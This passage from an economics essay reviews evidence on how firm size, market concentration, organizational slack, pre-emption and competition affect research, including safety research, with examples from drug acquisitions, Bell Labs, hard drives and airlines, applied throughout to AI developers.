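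A merger increases both firm size and concentration. If two firms that each sell 1.2 million units merge and keep all their customers, the new firm runs four different projects for the $4 million that the two firms had spent running the same two projects separately. Concentration helps here because it creates a bigger firm and ends the duplication. Market growth would give each firm the same incentive to run more projects without a merger, but the duplication would remain.

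The advantage also shrinks if a firm can sell its discovery or grow quickly. If a small firm could license its method to the whole industry at full value, its return would not depend on its own output. Cohen and Klepper (1996) argue in *Firm size and the nature of innovation within industries* that licensing and growth are harder for process improvements than for new products, so the return on process research depends more on a firm's present output. A start-up with a new product can attract customers or a company to acquire it, but one with a slightly cheaper production method usually needs its own production to profit from it.

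An AI developer with many users can likewise spread the cost of reliability research over more answers. The same reasoning applies to research that protects outsiders only if something makes the firm take the harm into account. Suppose that one of the $1 million projects prevents $0.50 of harm to outsiders for every unit sold. At the larger firm's 2.4 million units, it prevents $1.2 million of harm, but neither firm gains by running it. If the law made firms pay for the harm, the larger firm would run the project, while the smaller one would rather pay $0.6 million in compensation.

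### Basic and long-term research

Total R&D spending covers both long-term research, such as a search for new materials, and short-term work, such as changing a soap label. Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, therefore asked companies what their R&D money was for. He published results in 1980 and 1981 and summarised them in *R&D and Innovation* (1984). His evidence on firm size and concentration came from 108 firms that did about half of industrial R&D in the United States.

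| Type of R&D | The largest firms, compared with others | More concentrated industries, compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | A disproportionately large share in most industries | A smaller percentage of R&D (0.46) |
| Long-term projects | Perhaps a disproportionately large share | A smaller percentage (about 0.09, not significant) |
| Entirely new products and processes | Generally a disproportionately small share | A smaller percentage (about 0.09, not significant) |
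| Relatively risky projects | No consistent pattern | A larger percentage (0.15, not significant) |

The numbers in brackets measure the strength of the relationship, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect fit). Only the result for basic research was statistically significant, and Mansfield did not consider it very strong.

Mansfield's results for firm size agree with Nelson, since the largest firms tend to have the broadest range of products. His results for concentration do not support the idea that firms sheltered from rivals look further ahead. Size and concentration can have opposite relationships with basic research because a large company may do a great deal of it in an industry with many other large companies. Mansfield's comparison of industries has the same weakness that Scherer had found in studies of total research, since concentrated industries may have had less science to draw on. The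 results therefore do not establish that concentration reduces basic research, but anyone who believes that it increases long-term research has to explain why Mansfield did not find an increase.

Large firms also did less than their share of work on entirely new products and processes. Mansfield pointed out that basic research is different from radical new products, and a company can do basic research for decades without wanting such products. AT&T, for example, chose to keep some of Bell Labs' inventions off the market.

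Low returns do not seem to be why companies avoid long-term research. Mansfield found that between 1948 and 1966, productivity grew faster in industries where a larger share of R&D was long-term, holding constant spending on basic research and on applied R&D. He also found that chemical and petroleum firms that spent a larger share of their R&D budget on basic research introduced more major innovations. He called the innovation finding preliminary, since basic research may only be a sign of some other strength, such as good management. Lichtenberg and Siegel found that basic research raised productivity more than other R&D did.

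Becker, Hottenrott and Mukherjee (2022) cite work by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), among others, that documents a decline in corporate research, measured by the number of scientific articles companies publish. If large companies publish less science than they used to while remaining large, size alone cannot be enough to sustain publishing. But the number of articles falls both when a company closes a laboratory and when it tells its scientists to stop publishing. The difference matters a good deal for a company's own long-term research, but for safety research that rivals might copy, either change leaves other developers without the result. Becker and colleagues also note that new science-based industries, including AI, emerged over the same period, so corporate science was not disappearing everywhere.

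### Research to cut toxic emissions

Studies of total R&D or basic research cannot show how market structure affects research that protects outsiders. Scott and Scott come closer by studying American manufacturers' research on products that would release less of certain toxic chemicals, which a 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act had targeted for new regulation. The law did not require this research, which, like some AI safety research, mainly benefits people other than the firm and its customers.

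The data come from a 1993 survey of companies with substantial R&D budgets. Of the 132 companies in the analysis, only 37 spent anything on this research in 1992. Their spending ranged from $4,000 to $367.5 million and averaged about $12.4 million, so a single company accounted for roughly 80 percent of the total. Scott and Scott analysed the logarithm of spending, which keeps that company from dominating the estimates.

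Larger companies did more of this research, and their spending on it rose faster than sales, whereas Cohen and colleagues found that total R&D rises only in proportion to size. Companies in industries with heavy import competition did less. Scott and Scott suggest that foreign rivals may not have faced the same emissions standards, so domestic firms could not raise prices to recover the cost, and that import competition left less profit to pay for uncertain work. Both explanations support a version of the claim about secure profits, in a case where the research did reduce harm.

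The relationship between concentration and spending was U-shaped, with spending lowest in moderately concentrated industries. Scott and Scott reason that a firm with many rivals takes their progress as given and works harder to keep up, while a firm with two or three rivals is discouraged by each additional one, because being the only seller of a "green" product is worth far more than being one of several. The pattern became statistically very weak when they allowed for a more complicated curve, with a U and an upside-down U at different levels of concentration.

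The study covers a single year. Customers or regulators could measure whether a product released less of a listed chemical, so the closest match in AI is reliability research rather than the prevention of rare catastrophes. If the U-shaped relationship holds there, spending might rise when four developers become two and fall when forty become twenty.

Companies also spent more of their own money on the emissions problem when other firms or the government contributed, or when they worked in a joint venture. Scott and Scott suggest that partners may have made each company's research more valuable, or that companies may have looked for partners when the problem was already hard and expensive.

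## From 1963: Whether spare resources inside a firm pay for exploration and caution

Two firms with the same size and market share can differ in how much money their managers are free to spend. Resources a firm holds beyond what its current work requires are called organizational slack. Richard Cyert and James March made the idea central to *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which tried to describe how companies actually make decisions.

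Cyert and March saw a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom will leave if the rewards are too poor. Nobody knows exactly how little each group would accept, and bargaining takes time, so in good years the firm pays its members more than it has to. This excess is called slack. Suppose a firm takes in $100 million and could keep everyone it needs for $92 million. It has $8 million of slack, even if its accounts show no unusual profit because it spent $5 million on generous salaries and $3 million on an underused laboratory. In a bad year it can cut these extras before anyone essential leaves.

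Market power is one possible source of slack, since a firm that can raise its prices has more money to distribute, but a firm can have either without the other. In the four-firm AI market, firm A earned a rent of $1 billion and firm D earned none. If A has already promised its whole rent to the builders of a data centre, it has no slack. If D raises $600 million from investors and plans to spend only $450 million, it has $150 million of slack. *Informal Slack in Organisations* (McDonald, 2012) describes a common classification of slack into three types. Available slack can be used immediately, recoverable slack is tied up in current operations but could be released, and potential slack lies outside the firm, like the money D had not yet raised.

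*A Review and Analysis of the Effects of Financial Slack* (Lewis, 2013) collects reasons from earlier work why money from investors cannot fully replace a firm's own reserves. Research is secretive and hard to judge from outside. Investors cannot easily tell good projects from bad ones, so they charge more to fund any of them. Research also suffers when its budget fluctuates, because skilled staff are expensive to dismiss and replace. Uncommitted cash lets a firm keep a project going through a bad year or an unexpected cost.

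### Search with a problem and search without one

Cyert and March distinguished two ways in which a firm comes to look for something new. In what they called problemistic search, managers look for a remedy when results fall below a target. They look close to the symptom and to their existing methods, and they stop when results recover. Slack allows a firm to search even when results have not fallen short. *Motivating and Enabling Firm Innovation Effort* (Malen 2015) quotes Cyert and March's description of slack as "a source of funds for innovations that would not be approved" when resources are scarce. They added that such projects usually have strong support from some part of the organisation.

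Both kinds of search can produce safety research. If a travel chatbot invents refund rules and complaints rise, its developer's engineers will work on the problem until complaints fall. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe usually produces no complaints, so research into accidents that have never happened depends mostly on slack and on a group inside the firm that wants to do it.

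A regulator, or the company itself, can get around this by forbidding the release of any model that fails a test for dangerous behaviour. A failed test is then a shortfall like any other, and engineers have a reason to look for a remedy even in a firm with few spare resources. But they also have a reason to stop once the model passes, and a remedy found by looking close to the failure may improve the model's score more than its safety.

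Missing a performance target can also make a firm less cautious. Lewis reports that Greve (2003) found firms more likely to spend money on innovation when their performance fell short of managers' aspirations. Suzuki, a Japanese management researcher, links such shortfalls to a shift in managers' attention from the risks of a research project to solving the performance problem. These are risks to the firm, such as a costly failure. An AI developer that has fallen behind its rivals might well give less attention to risks to outsiders too, though neither study tested that.

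The economist Edith Penrose, writing shortly before Cyert and March, saw idle resources as a motive for search as well as a means. Managers feel pressure to find uses for idle engineers and machines because the company has already paid for them. Malen tested the two ideas together on 2,231 American manufacturers from 2000 to 2014. Firms with more spare staff and equipment had higher research intensity, and the relationship was stronger in firms that also had spare cash.

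### The curve in Nohria and Gulati's departments

The best-known test of whether slack helps innovation is Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati's *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996). They surveyed the managers of 264 departments in two multinational companies. They asked each manager how much the department's output would suffer over the next year if its staff spent 10 percent of their time on unrelated work, and if its budget fell by 10 percent. Departments whose managers expected little loss were counted as having a lot of slack. Managers also reported their departments' innovations, which could include any product, method or policy that was new to the department.

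Nohria and Gulati expected spare resources to affect innovation in two opposing ways. Spare resources let a department try things that might not work, but they also weaken discipline, so managers choose projects less carefully and take longer to stop the bad ones. If each extra experiment adds less than the one before while discipline keeps getting worse, innovation should rise with spare resources up to a point and then fall. Their data fitted this inverted U.

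Researchers usually look for such a curve by fitting an equation like I = a + bS − cS², where S is slack and I is innovation. When b and c are both positive, innovation peaks at S = b/(2c). In an invented example where a is 0, b is 4 and c is 0.5, innovation is 3.5 when slack is 1, peaks at 8 when slack is 4, and falls to 7.5 when slack is 5. If only a few departments have slack above 4, all the evidence for a decline comes from them, and a curve that levelled off without falling would fit the other departments about as well.

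Lewis, drawing on a 2006 paper by Herold and colleagues, reports that the evidence for a decline in innovation at high levels of slack relies on a few outliers, including in Nohria and Gulati's study. If innovation only levels off, a firm with a lot of slack wastes money but does as much research as one with moderate slack, whereas if innovation declines, the extra slack also reduces research.

The survey has other limits. An optimistic manager may overstate both the department's slack and its innovations, and a pessimistic one may understate both. A department that innovates successfully may get a bigger budget as a reward, in which case the innovation caused the slack. Since departments of one company draw on the same corporate finances, the comparison reflects how a company divides its resources, and it cannot show whether a company with more market power would innovate more.

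### Later tests

Terry Mousa and Chowdhury (2014), in *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, used company data instead of managers' opinions, covering a large sample of listed American firms from 1993 to 2011. They found a relationship between financial slack and research spending similar to the one described in earlier work, and it held in economic downturns. But spending is only an input. A firm with lax discipline might spend more on research and get less out of it, which is what the falling half of the curve is meant to capture.

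*A reexamination of the organizational slack and innovation relationship* grouped 437 manufacturers by their mix of slack. Firms with moderately high internal and potential slack innovated more, and firms with low to moderately low levels of every type innovated least. Two older meta-analyses, by Damanpour in 1991 on innovation and by Daniel and colleagues in 2004 on company performance, generally found positive relationships with slack, according to Carnes, Xu and colleagues in *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship*. These positive relationships are compatible with an inverted U if most firms are on its rising side.

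The studies mostly agree that firms with very few spare resources innovate less. They agree much less about firms with many spare resources, which might include dominant firms with secure profits.

There is less evidence that slack favours exploratory research. Voss and colleagues predicted that firms with plenty of slack would take on riskier, exploratory projects and that firms with little would stick to exploiting what they already knew, but Lewis reports that their study supported neither prediction. None of these studies measured precaution. Research on airlines comes closer by comparing profits with accident rates.

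### Free cash and the quiet life

Some economists think managers waste most of what they are free to spend. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), Michael Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left over after a firm has funded every project expected to earn more than its cost of capital. The cost of capital is the return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. Shareholders would like this money back, but managers prefer to keep it because a larger company brings them more power and often more pay.

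Jensen's main example was the American oil industry after 1973. Higher prices filled the companies with cash just as the industry needed to shrink. Managers kept spending heavily on exploration although the average return was below the cost of capital, and some bought businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil acquired the owner of a department store chain. Jensen recommended debt because a company that owes interest has to pay out the cash. According to McDonald, Jensen later argued that plentiful resources let managers approve "pet projects" that benefit a person or a department but not the company.

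By Jensen's definition, a good deal of safety research is also waste. A manager at firm A who paid for its method of detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models would lose shareholders money, although the four developers together would gain. Jensen objects that loose control lets managers fund unprofitable projects, but the same loose control might let a firm protect outsiders at its own expense. Stricter control by shareholders would stop both the department-store purchase and the detection method. Whether looser control does more good than harm depends on what the managers want to do with the money.

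In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied what managers want. Thirty American states passed laws between 1985 and 1991 that made hostile takeovers harder, which shielded managers from buyers who might replace them. Each law covered companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare factories in the same place whose parent companies fell under different laws.

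Wages rose in the protected companies, especially for white-collar workers, which broadly fits Cyert and March's account of slack. The companies closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Empire-building managers of the kind Jensen feared would have opened more factories, but these managers seem to have avoided difficult decisions about both closing and opening them. The paper's title echoes the economist John Hicks, who wrote in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits was a quiet life.

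The finding doesn't apply directly to a concentrated market, because protection from takeovers differs from protection from rival products. Bertrand and Mullainathan also didn't measure research. But their finding is evidence against assuming that secure managers become far-sighted. Managers who want a quiet life at an AI developer might slow work on more capable models, which could lower the shared hazard for a while. They might equally avoid starting a difficult safety programme or publishing an awkward result.

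### From spare resources to safety work

A firm with spare resources can afford to be cautious, but someone there still has to prefer caution to other uses of those resources. Carnes and colleagues propose a model in which a firm's competitive behaviour directs how it uses its spare resources. If so, an AI developer in a close race might put its spare money into a larger model or a price cut. More spare resources could then raise the risk, because the firm would have more money to spend on speed.

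The spare resources also have to be the kind the research needs. Much AI safety research needs computing power, or compute, to run and retrain large models. A developer may have billions of dollars in the bank but no idle chips, because its product teams take every new chip as it arrives. Malen similarly concludes from the manufacturers he studied that a rival's cash is a poor guide to its plans unless it also has employees or equipment to spare.

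A company can have both shortage and slack at once. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* traces both to differences in what people in a firm know and want. Suppose a safety project is worth 110 units of compute to head office. Only the research team knows whether it needs 40, 60 or 100 units, and each is equally likely. If head office always grants 100, it gains 10. If it offers 60, the project goes ahead in two cases out of three and head office gains 50 each time, or about 33 on average. If it offers 40, the average gain is about 23, so head office does best to offer 60. The team then has 20 units of slack if the project needs only 40, but if it needs 100, the shortage stops a worthwhile project.

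Reserving a share of compute in advance would avoid that bargaining. This is one attraction of promises such as OpenAI's in 2023 to give research on controlling very capable AI 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. But a firm can still decide to drop the reserve.

Slack that a firm can easily put into research is also easy to take away. Malen notes that managers may stop supporting research with uncertain returns when they find a more urgent use for its resources. If a rival releases a better model, a firm can move spare chips from a safety experiment to a product within days, but it cannot redirect a data centre under construction that quickly. Love and Nohria's *Reducing slack* (2005) treats the mass layoffs at large industrial firms between 1977 and 1993 as attempts to remove slack, and argues that the effect on a firm's performance depends partly on how much slack it had.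 If managers look only at the firm's performance, closing a team whose work protects only outsiders will look like a saving, at least until there is an accident.

Managers can try to reserve resources for innovation. In around 30 interviews at six British organisations, McDonald asked people what they would do first to encourage innovation if they had unlimited power. By far the most common answer was time, particularly time with no set output. One software company's managing director wanted "time to gaze out the window". A drinks company had appointed a full-time innovation manager, but one and two years later he was still trying to shed duties from his old job because the company was short of staff.

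A defence manufacturer had more success with two separate, generously funded teams set up to develop important new products. McDonald thought such arrangements could help particular innovations but also gave everyone else in the company the impression that innovating was unusual behaviour. At an AI developer, a separate safety team may complete its research and still have little influence on the people who decide when to release a model.

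## 1982 to 2020: When incumbents pre-empt rivals and when they hold back

A company with money and a capable research team may still not want what the team finds, as with AT&T and some Bell Labs inventions. Arrow's replacement effect gives one reason for such reluctance, but Arrow assumed that nobody else could enter the monopolist's market. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption and found that a monopolist could have a stronger reason to innovate than a potential entrant.

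### Bidding to keep a rival out

In Arrow's example, an invention that cuts costs from 60 to 50 a unit raises a protected monopolist's profit from 400 to 625, so it is worth 225 to the monopolist. It is worth more if a newcomer will patent it when the monopolist doesn't. With costs of 50 a unit, the newcomer could charge just under 60, a price the monopolist couldn't match without a loss. The newcomer would sell 40 units and earn about 400, and the monopolist would earn nothing. The patent is therefore worth 625 to the monopolist, while the newcomer would pay at most 400 for it.

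Gilbert and Newbery modeled the contest as an auction in which the firm that spends most on research always wins the patent. The monopolist can spend slightly more than 400, win, and end up about 225 better off than if it had let the newcomer in. This is pre-emption, which means innovating or buying an innovation first so that a rival cannot use it to enter. The monopolist can afford to outbid the newcomer because one seller earns more than two competing sellers together.

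The same arithmetic for inventions of different sizes gives these values:

| New cost per unit | Monopolist that nobody can challenge | Monopolist facing a newcomer | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20.25 | 420.25 | 40 |
| 50 | 225 | 625 | 400 |
| 30 | 825 | 1,225 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 2,025 |

The threat of entry raises each invention's value to the monopolist by 400, its entire old profit. An invention's value to the monopolist exceeds its value to the newcomer by the most for small improvements, and the two values are equal in the last row. There the newcomer's most profitable price is 55, below the monopolist's old cost of 60, so the old method no longer limits what the newcomer can charge. Economists call such an invention drastic.

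A monopolist may even want a patent it will never use. Suppose a newcomer could patent a method that costs 62 a unit, more than the monopolist's own, and the two firms would each choose how much to make and accept the resulting price. The newcomer would sell 12 units at 74 and earn 144. The monopolist's profit would fall from 400 to 196, so it would pay up to 204 for the patent just to keep the newcomer out. Norbäck et al. (2020) credit Gilbert and Newbery with this idea of "sleeping patents".

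### What pre-emption depends on

In his later survey, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert explains that the pre-emption result rests on strong assumptions. The highest spender must be nearly certain to win the patent, the patent must be the only way into the market, and the incumbent must face no competition in the old product.

Few concentrated markets meet the last condition. Suppose four equal firms with costs of 60 share the market, and a new method would cut the cost to 59. An existing firm earns 77 if it wins the patent and 42 if a newcomer does, so the patent is worth 35 to it. The patent is worth 56 to the newcomer, which would earn nothing without it. The economist John Vickers showed in 1985 that the newcomer values the patent more whenever the cost saving is small enough. All the existing firms would benefit from keeping the newcomer out, but whichever one bought the patent would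 bear the whole cost. Four AI developers therefore have a weaker motive to pre-empt than one would, at least for small improvements.

Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the newcomer could not sell its patent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that if the newcomer could sell, the firm that was better at research would win the race, and the two firms would then make a deal. In the example, any price between 400 and 625 would leave both better off. One firm would still end up with all the production, but the monopolist would not need to race, because it could let others do the research and buy the result.

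### A race with an uncertain finish

Research seldom works like an auction, because a firm that spends more may still lose. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum modeled it instead as a race in which spending raises a firm's chance of making the discovery at each moment but does not guarantee success. She concluded that the incumbent invests less than a challenger and so patents the innovation "less often than not", as she put it in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1984), a reply to Gilbert and Newbery.

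A simplified race shows why. Treat the profits in the example as yearly, and suppose that investors want a return of 10 percent a year. Winning a yearly profit of W for ever is then worth W ÷ 0.1. Suppose each firm has the same yearly rate of success, h, for the same research budget, and that the loser earns nothing. If a firm now earns a profit of π a year, staying in the race is worth

(π + h × W ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.1 + 2h)

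before research costs. For the monopolist π is 400 and for the newcomer it is zero. By succeeding today, a firm exchanges the value of staying in the race for the value of winning. The bigger the gain from this exchange, the more the firm should spend to hurry.

| Each firm's yearly success rate | Cost falls to 50: monopolist's gain | Cost falls to 50: newcomer's gain | Cost falls to 10: monopolist's gain | Cost falls to 10: newcomer's gain |
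|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2,396 | 3,667 | 15,229 | 18,563 |
| 10 percent | 2,833 | 2,667 | 12,167 | 13,500 |
| 30 percent | 3,000 | 2,286 | 11,000 | 11,571 |

The newcomer always has more reason to hurry towards the drastic invention, because the monopolist still earns 400 a year during the race. For the smaller invention, the monopolist can take its time when the newcomer is unlikely to succeed soon. Once the newcomer's success rate exceeds about 8 percent a year, the monopolist has more reason to hurry than the newcomer does. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert similarly says that Reinganum's result holds for drastic inventions and only some others. He found plausible examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate.

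A large lead can also let a firm relax. In some models, a firm makes a discovery once it has accumulated enough research. Firms with similar stocks of knowledge race hard, but a rival that falls far enough behind gives up. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailboat that wins by blocking its competitors' wind, without extra sail. In other models, a lagging firm can always catch up through luck, and some lagging firms outspend a leader that has eased off.

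Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* disputes the view that incumbents are slower when success is uncertain. It argues that an incumbent has more reason to invest than any outsider if anyone can join the race and the incumbent can commit in advance to a level of research. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is stronger, because a dominant firm may be both comfortable in its position and threatened by rivals.

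### Hard disk drives

The hard disk industry is a good place to measure the two effects together because its products changed often. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the standard disk shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5, and many manufacturers disappeared with each change. Only about half of the established firms ever launched a drive of the next size, and those that did launched about two years after the newcomers.

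Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. In his model, each firm looks ahead and decides every year whether to launch the new drive, carry on with the old one or leave the industry. He used sales data to estimate how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes, then found the launch costs that best explained what firms did. These estimates let him simulate the industry with one motive removed at a time.

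Igami's 2013 draft reports the simulation results. It measures the delay as the average gap over the early years, in percentage points, between the share of newcomers and the share of incumbents that had launched the new drive.

| Simulated industry | Gap between newcomers and incumbents |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 10.32 points |
| Incumbents ignore the damage to their old product | 5.27 points |
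| Firms ignore their effect on rivals' decisions | 16.45 points |
| Incumbents and newcomers have the same launch costs | 51.73 points |

Igami removed the replacement effect, which he calls cannibalization, by splitting each incumbent in his model into two firms, one making old drives and the other free to launch new ones. This roughly halved the gap between incumbents and newcomers. Without pre-emption, the gap would have been more than 50 percent wider. Pre-emption was therefore a strong motive, with an effect about as large as the replacement effect, but incumbents still lagged behind newcomers. In the published paper, the replacement effect accounts for at least 57 percent of the gap.

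The simulations are also evidence against the usual explanation that large firms are slow because they are bureaucratic, because launching cost incumbents less than half as much as it cost newcomers. But the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the industry, and Igami concedes that newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself.

Incumbents in the model also hurried only briefly. Their yearly chance of launching the new drives rose to 37 percent in 1988, just before demand took off, then fell to about 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making the drives, and latecomers had little to gain. If AI developers behave the same way, they will feel the most pressure to hurry when several of them expect a new kind of system to become profitable soon, which may also be when careful testing matters most.

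Firms in the industry already knew which disk size was coming, so the study is about when they launched a known product. It covers little of the search for new knowledge and no safety research. Igami also found that hurrying to launch can be expensive for society. In a simulation with a broad patent announced in advance, firms spent $13.9 billion on launches instead of $39.5 billion. Consumers gained less, but total welfare was 0.5 percent higher because fewer firms paid for the same transition.

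### Drug companies that buy projects and close them

Salant pointed out that a monopolist can buy a newcomer's invention, but it could also do so to stop the invention from being developed. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for such purchases in the drug industry, where public records of clinical trials let researchers follow a project before and after a company changes hands. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's products when both treated the same disease by the same biological mechanism.

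Cunningham and two colleagues write in Microeconomic Insights that overlapping projects were about 23 percent less likely to continue after the purchase than similar projects bought by companies with no overlap. They estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 50 a year, were made to shut down a competing project. Firms closed more of these projects when they had strong market power, either because they had few competitors or because their own patents had many years left.

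The motive follows from the replacement effect. Suppose a company earns $400 million a year from one drug, and a small firm is developing another that works equally well. The company gains little by finishing the second drug, since it would take most of its sales from the first. If the small firm finished it, the two drugs would compete and prices would fall. The company may therefore pay more for the project than any buyer who would finish it, and then drop it to save the cost of finishing it.

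Cunningham and colleagues checked several other reasons a buyer might stop a project. They found that the buyers were not simply delaying the work or choosing the better of two similar projects. The buyers did not use the acquired technology to start similar drugs, as one would expect if they had wanted the science. Nor did they seem to be buying the staff, since most of the inventors left and those who stayed became less productive. The deals were also unusually common just below the size at which American antitrust officials examine a merger, which suggests that the buyers wanted to avoid scrutiny.

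Even so, fewer than one in ten acquisitions was a killer acquisition, and the prospect of selling to a large company may encourage people to start small ones. The estimates count projects that stopped, so they leave out research that nobody began because an incumbent was dominant, as well as the harm to patients who would have had a cheaper or better drug.

### What Bell Labs did with magnetic recording

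AT&T suppressed an invention by one of its own employees. According to Communications of the ACM's *Bell Labs and Centralized Innovation*, the engineer Clarence Hickman had a secret telephone answering machine in his Bell Labs office in early 1935. It was about six feet tall and recorded on magnetic tape.

AT&T soon ordered the laboratory to stop all research into magnetic storage. The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company's archives about sixty years later and published an article on the episode in 1993. Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* quotes Clark's judgement that AT&T's managers hid the laboratory's successes, refused to develop magnetic recording for consumers and "actively discouraged its development and use by others".

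AT&T's motive is less certain than its decision. A MetaFilter forum post, *The very knowledge that it was possible to record a conversation* (2010), quotes an explanation that managers feared people would use the telephone much less if they knew they might be recorded. If so, AT&T worried that the existence of a new technology would make its telephone service less attractive, whereas the incumbent in Arrow's model is reluctant to replace its own product with a better one.

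A single episode cannot show how often monopolists suppress inventions, and this one has been exaggerated. AT&T concealed its research for sixty years, but competitors were selling magnetic answering machines in the United States by 1953. Magnetic tape reached the country mainly through imports of German technology. A monopolist that neglects an invention can do less damage if someone abroad is developing it.

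### Opening Bell's patents in 1956

The 1956 settlement that made AT&T's patents free to use was a rare test of what happens when a dominant firm loses control of its inventions. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched each Bell patent with similar patents from other companies and counted how often later inventors cited each one. Citations roughly measure follow-on innovation, since a patent cites earlier patents it builds on. If inventors began to cite Bell's patents more than the matched ones after 1956, the settlement was probably the reason.

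Follow-on innovation rose, and the increase lasted. In a 2017 draft, Watzinger and colleagues estimated the increase at 17 percent and found that young and small companies were responsible for most of it. The case supports the view that a dominant firm's patents had been holding others back. But innovation rose only outside telecommunications, probably because the settlement opened the patents but left Bell as a monopoly that ran most of the telephone network and made its own equipment. A small company could use Bell's transistor patents to make a hearing aid and sell it to anybody, but if it made a better telephone switch, its main potential customer was Bell.

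The study measures what other firms did with inventions Bell had already made, not whether Bell would have invented as much if it had expected to give its patents away. Forcing an inventor to share old patents once does little to weaken its incentive to invent if nobody expects it to happen again, but a standing rule might weaken that incentive a good deal.

Safety methods would be worth opening up in the same way, perhaps more so, because rivals' use of them also protects the inventor. But the telecommunications result suggests a limit. If a dominant AI developer had to license its method for detecting deceptive behaviour in models, other developers could use it on their own systems. An independent auditor with a free licence, however, still could not test the dominant developer's models without access to them.

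### Findings that threaten a product

The replacement effect works slightly differently for safety research, because a discovery that an incumbent's product is dangerous may reduce the firm's existing profit without giving it anything new to sell.

Suppose the earlier monopolist, with costs of 60 and a profit of 400, sells a product that does each buyer 20 of harm that nobody yet knows about. A newcomer could enter with a safe but otherwise identical product. If buyers learn of the harm, each will pay 20 less for the dangerous version. Making the product safe adds nothing to the cost of production.

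| Who studies the harm | Monopolist's profit | Newcomer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 | 0 |
| The monopolist, which publishes the finding but has no remedy | 100 | 0 |
| The monopolist, which also sells a safe version | 400 | 0 |
| The newcomer, which publishes the finding and sells a safe version | 0 | 400 |

If no newcomer can enter, the monopolist has no commercial reason to investigate. It pays for the research whether it finds a remedy and gets back to 400 or fails and loses 300.

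If a newcomer might find the harm first, the monopolist could lose the whole 400, so it has as strong a reason to investigate as the newcomer does. The motive to pre-empt rivals therefore extends to safety, and in this case the threat of entry encourages safety research more than secure profit does. An AI company whose chatbot gives bad medical advice has some reason to fix it before a competitor runs an advertisement comparing their chatbots.

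This depends on buyers caring about the harm and believing the newcomer. Both conditions fail for a catastrophe that falls mostly on outsiders, so a newcomer could not win the market with a model that made that catastrophe less likely, and the incumbent would have no competitive reason to develop such a model first. But a finding that the incumbent's model could cause a catastrophe might still lead to regulatory action, a lawsuit or a ban, which would give the incumbent a reason to avoid the research.

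Work that makes a product easier to sell is different because nobody at the company has a reason to hide the result. If a method for reducing errors makes buyers willing to pay 10 more for each unit, the monopolist's profit rises from 400 to 625, just as it would if its unit cost fell by 10. The ordinary replacement effect still makes this worth less to the monopolist than to a newcomer. The same safety team might produce both a test showing that a chatbot has become more accurate, which helps sales, and a test showing that it encourages some users to harm themselves, which creates a legal problem.

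An incumbent's reluctance to damage its existing business can also delay a dangerous product. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google had a chatbot that it kept from the public. It may have been protecting its search advertising, worried about harmful answers, or both. Outsiders are safer while an incumbent delays a risky system, even if it does so only to protect its old profits. But such an incumbent has little reason to use the delay for safety research, and once a rival comes close, it has a strong reason to release the system quickly to pre-empt the rival.

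## 1990 to 2017: What competition did to safety in aviation, nuclear power and banking

The studies of disk drives, drugs and patents measure innovation, and a firm can innovate without being careful. In a few other industries, economists have compared records of accidents, malfunctions or risky lending with firms' profits or the competition they faced. Competition seems to have made banks and vehicle testing stations less careful. It did no measurable harm to safety at nuclear plants, and the airline evidence is mixed.

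### Airline profits and accidents

An airline can spend money on safety by servicing its aircraft more often, training its crews for longer or replacing old planes. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, had no reliable figures for such spending, so she compared profits with accidents at 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. The average airline had about 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years. For events this rare she used a Poisson model, the standard tool for analysing small counts:

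expected accidents = flights × e^(b × profit margin + other terms)

If b is −1, one extra percentage point of margin lowers the accident rate by about 1 percent. The other terms control for flight length, the airline's experience, its share of foreign flights, the hazards of flying in Alaska and changes over time. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits.

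Rose estimated b at −0.97. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. On its own, this estimate falls slightly short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The estimated effect became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the idea that good management explains both the profits and the safety.

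The link was strongest at small airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents. At the six largest, profit had no clear effect. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may raise money more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, may watch them more closely. Accidents are so rare that the differences between size groups in the accident data could be due to chance.

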